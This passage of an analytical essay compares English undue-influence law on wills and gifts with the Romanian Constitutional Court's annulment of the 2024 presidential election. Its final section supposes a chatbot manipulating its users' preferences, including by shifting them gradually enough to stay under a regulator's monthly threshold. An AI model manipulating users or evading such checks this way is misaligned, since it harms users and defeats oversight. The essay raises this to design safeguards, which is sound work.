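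In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, proposed moving wills some way towards this approach. Courts could infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it, and the burden of proof could then shift, according to Ashfords. Macfarlanes reports that the Commission proposed this because the influence often happens in private, where challengers can't get evidence of it. The change would probably catch more bullies, but it would also require more people in Rita's position to disprove an accusation about private conversations with someone who has died. In June 2026 the burden was still on the challenger, according to Wansbroughs' *Persuasion vs Coercion* (2026).

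If a challenge succeeds, the will is invalid, and the property passes under the last valid will or, if there is none, under the rules for people who die without one. A living giver can recover her gift. The abuse of her trust doesn't reduce her right to decide what happens to her property, so once she is free of the influence, she can give it away again, even to the same person.

When a court rejects a will because of undue influence, it can't ask the dead testator what he wanted, so it falls back on a decision he made earlier. That decision may be out of date, but the judge doesn't have to guess what he would have written without the undue influence.

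### The Romanian election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had given him about 5% on average, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2024). He was due to face the liberal Elena Lasconi in a runoff on 8 December.

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December the judges unanimously annulled the entire election, although Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff. Nobody had asked them to reopen the case. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), summarises their main grounds:

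1. One candidate, plainly Georgescu, had benefited from aggressive promotion through social media algorithms, in a way that got around electoral law.
2. Material promoting him didn't carry the labels that the law requires on electoral advertising.
3. He had declared no campaign spending at all, which was hard to reconcile with the size of his campaign.

The judges concluded that all this had misinformed voters, distorted their votes and put the other candidates at a disadvantage. According to Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, the public evidence consisted mainly of the declassified notes from the interior ministry and three other state agencies. Romania's defence council had also reported cyberattacks and said that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment.

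Some critics of the decision had no sympathy for Georgescu. Lasconi, who might have won the runoff, called it "trampling on democracy". Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible link between Georgescu and Russia. *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round* (Ragone, 2026) criticises the decision for its debatable evidence and poor reasoning. Ragone, a legal scholar, worries that judges who protect democracy this way may lose the public trust they need to do it. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer the accusations.

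Defenders reply that the judges had to act because digital manipulation had massively distorted the will of the voters. A good general argument also supports them. If no court could ever cancel an election over campaign violations, a candidate who broke the rules and won could pay the fine and take office.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint in February 2025 without deciding whether the annulment was justified. The right to free elections that he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and the judges held that Romania's president isn't part of one.

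### When may a court cancel an election?

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, published its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*. The report doesn't judge the Romanian decision, but several of its recommendations are awkward for Romania's Constitutional Court.

The Commission's main condition is that irregularities may have changed the outcome. It thinks requiring proof of an actual change would be too demanding, but that there must be "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require a change to be more likely than not, while in Austria it is enough that officials broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation. Austria's Constitutional Court cancelled the 2016 presidential runoff on that basis, without evidence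 of deliberate fraud.

It is harder to tell whether illegal campaigning changed a result than whether lost ballots did. If officials lose 300 ballots and the winner is 1,000 votes ahead, the lost ballots can't have changed the result. There is no similar count of the voters won over by illegal campaigning, and even a good estimate of its average effect would leave a wide range of possible numbers. The Commission therefore asks judges to be especially open about their methods and reasoning in cases of illegal campaigning.

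It also separates what a candidate says from how he pays for it and spreads it. The Commission doubts that the content of campaign messages could justify an annulment, because freedom of expression usually covers political statements. Hidden funding and breaches of transparency rules can justify one if serious enough. This distinction is useful to anyone worried about the origin of preferences, because a judge can find that a candidate hid his spending without deciding whether any voter had good reasons for supporting him.

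On procedure, the Commission says that courts should act on their own initiative only in exceptional circumstances, hear the people affected, and never rely solely on classified intelligence. Iohannis had declassified the intelligence notes, so the Romanian judges did not clearly violate the last requirement, but the hearing requirement is harder for them to meet.

In November 2026 the Romanian presidency said that the evidence had been incomplete at the time, but that later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the judges didn't need to quantify the campaign's effect, since a candidate polling at 3% two weeks before the vote had finished with 23% (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). That jump was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the illegal part of the campaign probably changed the outcome. The polls may have been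 wrong, and many voters may have discovered a candidate they liked through legal videos.

### The repeat vote and the investigations

Romania held the election again in May 2025, and Nicușor Dan won. The Constitutional Court's ruling had not banned Georgescu from running again (Pieńkowski 2024, *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*), but the authorities later kept him off the ballot. La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l'annullamento delle elezioni*, an Italian newspaper article sympathetic to him, presents this as part of a political campaign against him. Whatever the reasons, his exclusion made the second vote a less complete remedy, because the two million people who had chosen him each got a full vote again but couldn't cast it for him. In most of the countries the Venice Commission surveyed in 2009, a candidate whose violations led to an annulment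 could stand again.

Later investigations have supported parts of the case but haven't settled it. Dan said in November 2026 that a TikTok report had identified 27,000 accounts acting in coordination, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*. If that is right, it strongly supports the claim that someone manipulated the platform, but it doesn't show how many votes the accounts changed. HotNews.ro's *VIDEO Nicușor Dan* reports that he also acknowledged that nobody could have analysed the full use of social media in the 24 hours before the ruling. Dan is not a neutral witness, since he won office in the repeat election.

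Investigators were still tracing the campaign money that month, according to Știrile ProTV's *Nicuşor Dan, despre raportul privind anularea alegerilor*. An analysis that Dan presented to European leaders in October 2025 attributed a large disinformation network to Russia (B1 TV's *Cum arată raportul prezentat de Nicușor Dan privind anularea alegerilor* quotes it at length). He now says that Russian influence was real but wasn't the legal ground for the annulment. The opposition party AUR disputes both the legal basis and the evidence about Russia. As of 27 November 2026, Dan had not published the full report he promised.

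Prosecutors have charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to cause violence in Bucharest. The plan dates from 7 December 2024, the day after the annulment, according to Romania Insider's *Court rules to continue coup d'état trial of far-right Romanian politician*. The verdict therefore wouldn't show whether his online campaign had been legal.

### Cancelling the decision and leaving the voters alone

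| Question | English wills | The Romanian election |
|---|---|---|
| How strong must the proof be? | Coercion must be more probable than an innocent explanation, and judges usually start by assuming it is unlikely | The Venice Commission asks for clearly established violations; the judges relied on intelligence notes that nobody had fully checked |
| Must the influence have changed the result? | Yes, the will must have resulted from it | The Commission asks whether it may have; the judges inferred a distortion without estimating its size |
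| Who decides? | A court, when someone challenges the will | The Constitutional Court, on its own initiative |
| What is the remedy? | The will fails, and an earlier will or the default rules apply | The whole election is void, and everyone votes again |

In will cases, the English courts demand more proof that the influence made a difference, perhaps because they can examine one person's circumstances in detail, which no court could do for two million voters.

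Judges didn't change the weight of anyone's preference in either case. The Romanian judges cancelled every vote, including those of people who had never seen Georgescu's videos. They didn't try to identify the voters who had been won over on TikTok, reduce his total by a percentage or work out how people would have voted after a fair campaign. This was hard on Lasconi's supporters, but it treated Georgescu's supporters the same as other voters.

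Courts sometimes correct a count directly. Ragone mentions that in March 2025, after a recount, Bulgaria's Constitutional Court ruled that the election of 17 members of parliament was unlawful because of irregularities that included forged ballots. But a forged ballot doesn't express any voter's preference, so officials can remove it without discounting anyone's vote.

The Venice Commission observes that a repeat election is never a real repetition, because circumstances will have changed. Romanians voted in May 2025 knowing about the allegations, the annulment and the protests, which may also have influenced them. The advantage of the new vote was that other people had five months to argue against the original campaign.

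### An aggregator that never stops counting

This remedy requires a distinct decision that a court can cancel. There may be no such decision when a chatbot keeps learning from its users' ratings, because the ratings are not all counted on a set date.

The company could save old versions and return to one from before the manipulation, much as a court returns to an earlier will. But if it discovered in September that the chatbot had manipulated users in March, it would have to discard every update since then, because the later ratings came from people the March version had influenced. Those people would also keep their new preferences, and their ratings could soon train the restored version to behave like the one it replaced.

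Gradual influence is even harder to catch. If a regulator cancelled any monthly update that followed a shift of more than 5 points in users' preferences, a system that shifted them by 1 point a month would never break the rule, though it could move them 12 points in a year. It is also unclear who would complain, because a user who likes what the chatbot has taught her to like has no reason to look for evidence, unlike a disappointed relative or a losing candidate.

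The rule for lifetime gifts may help more with chatbots than the rule for wills. Many people confide in chatbots, and the company that runs a chatbot may gain from what its users come to want and holds most of the records. If users' preferences moved sharply in the company's favour, a regulator could require it to explain the change without first proving manipulation.

Designers could also create something like a polling day. They might leave a system unchanged for six months, collect new ratings, and let an independent body decide whether to accept them before the next update. If the body rejected the ratings, the company would have to collect them again and would need an interim arrangement, as Romania did when the Constitutional Court told Iohannis to stay in office until the country elected his successor. Keeping the current version running is the obvious choice, but that may be the version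 that influenced people in the first place, and it would keep influencing them until they were asked again.
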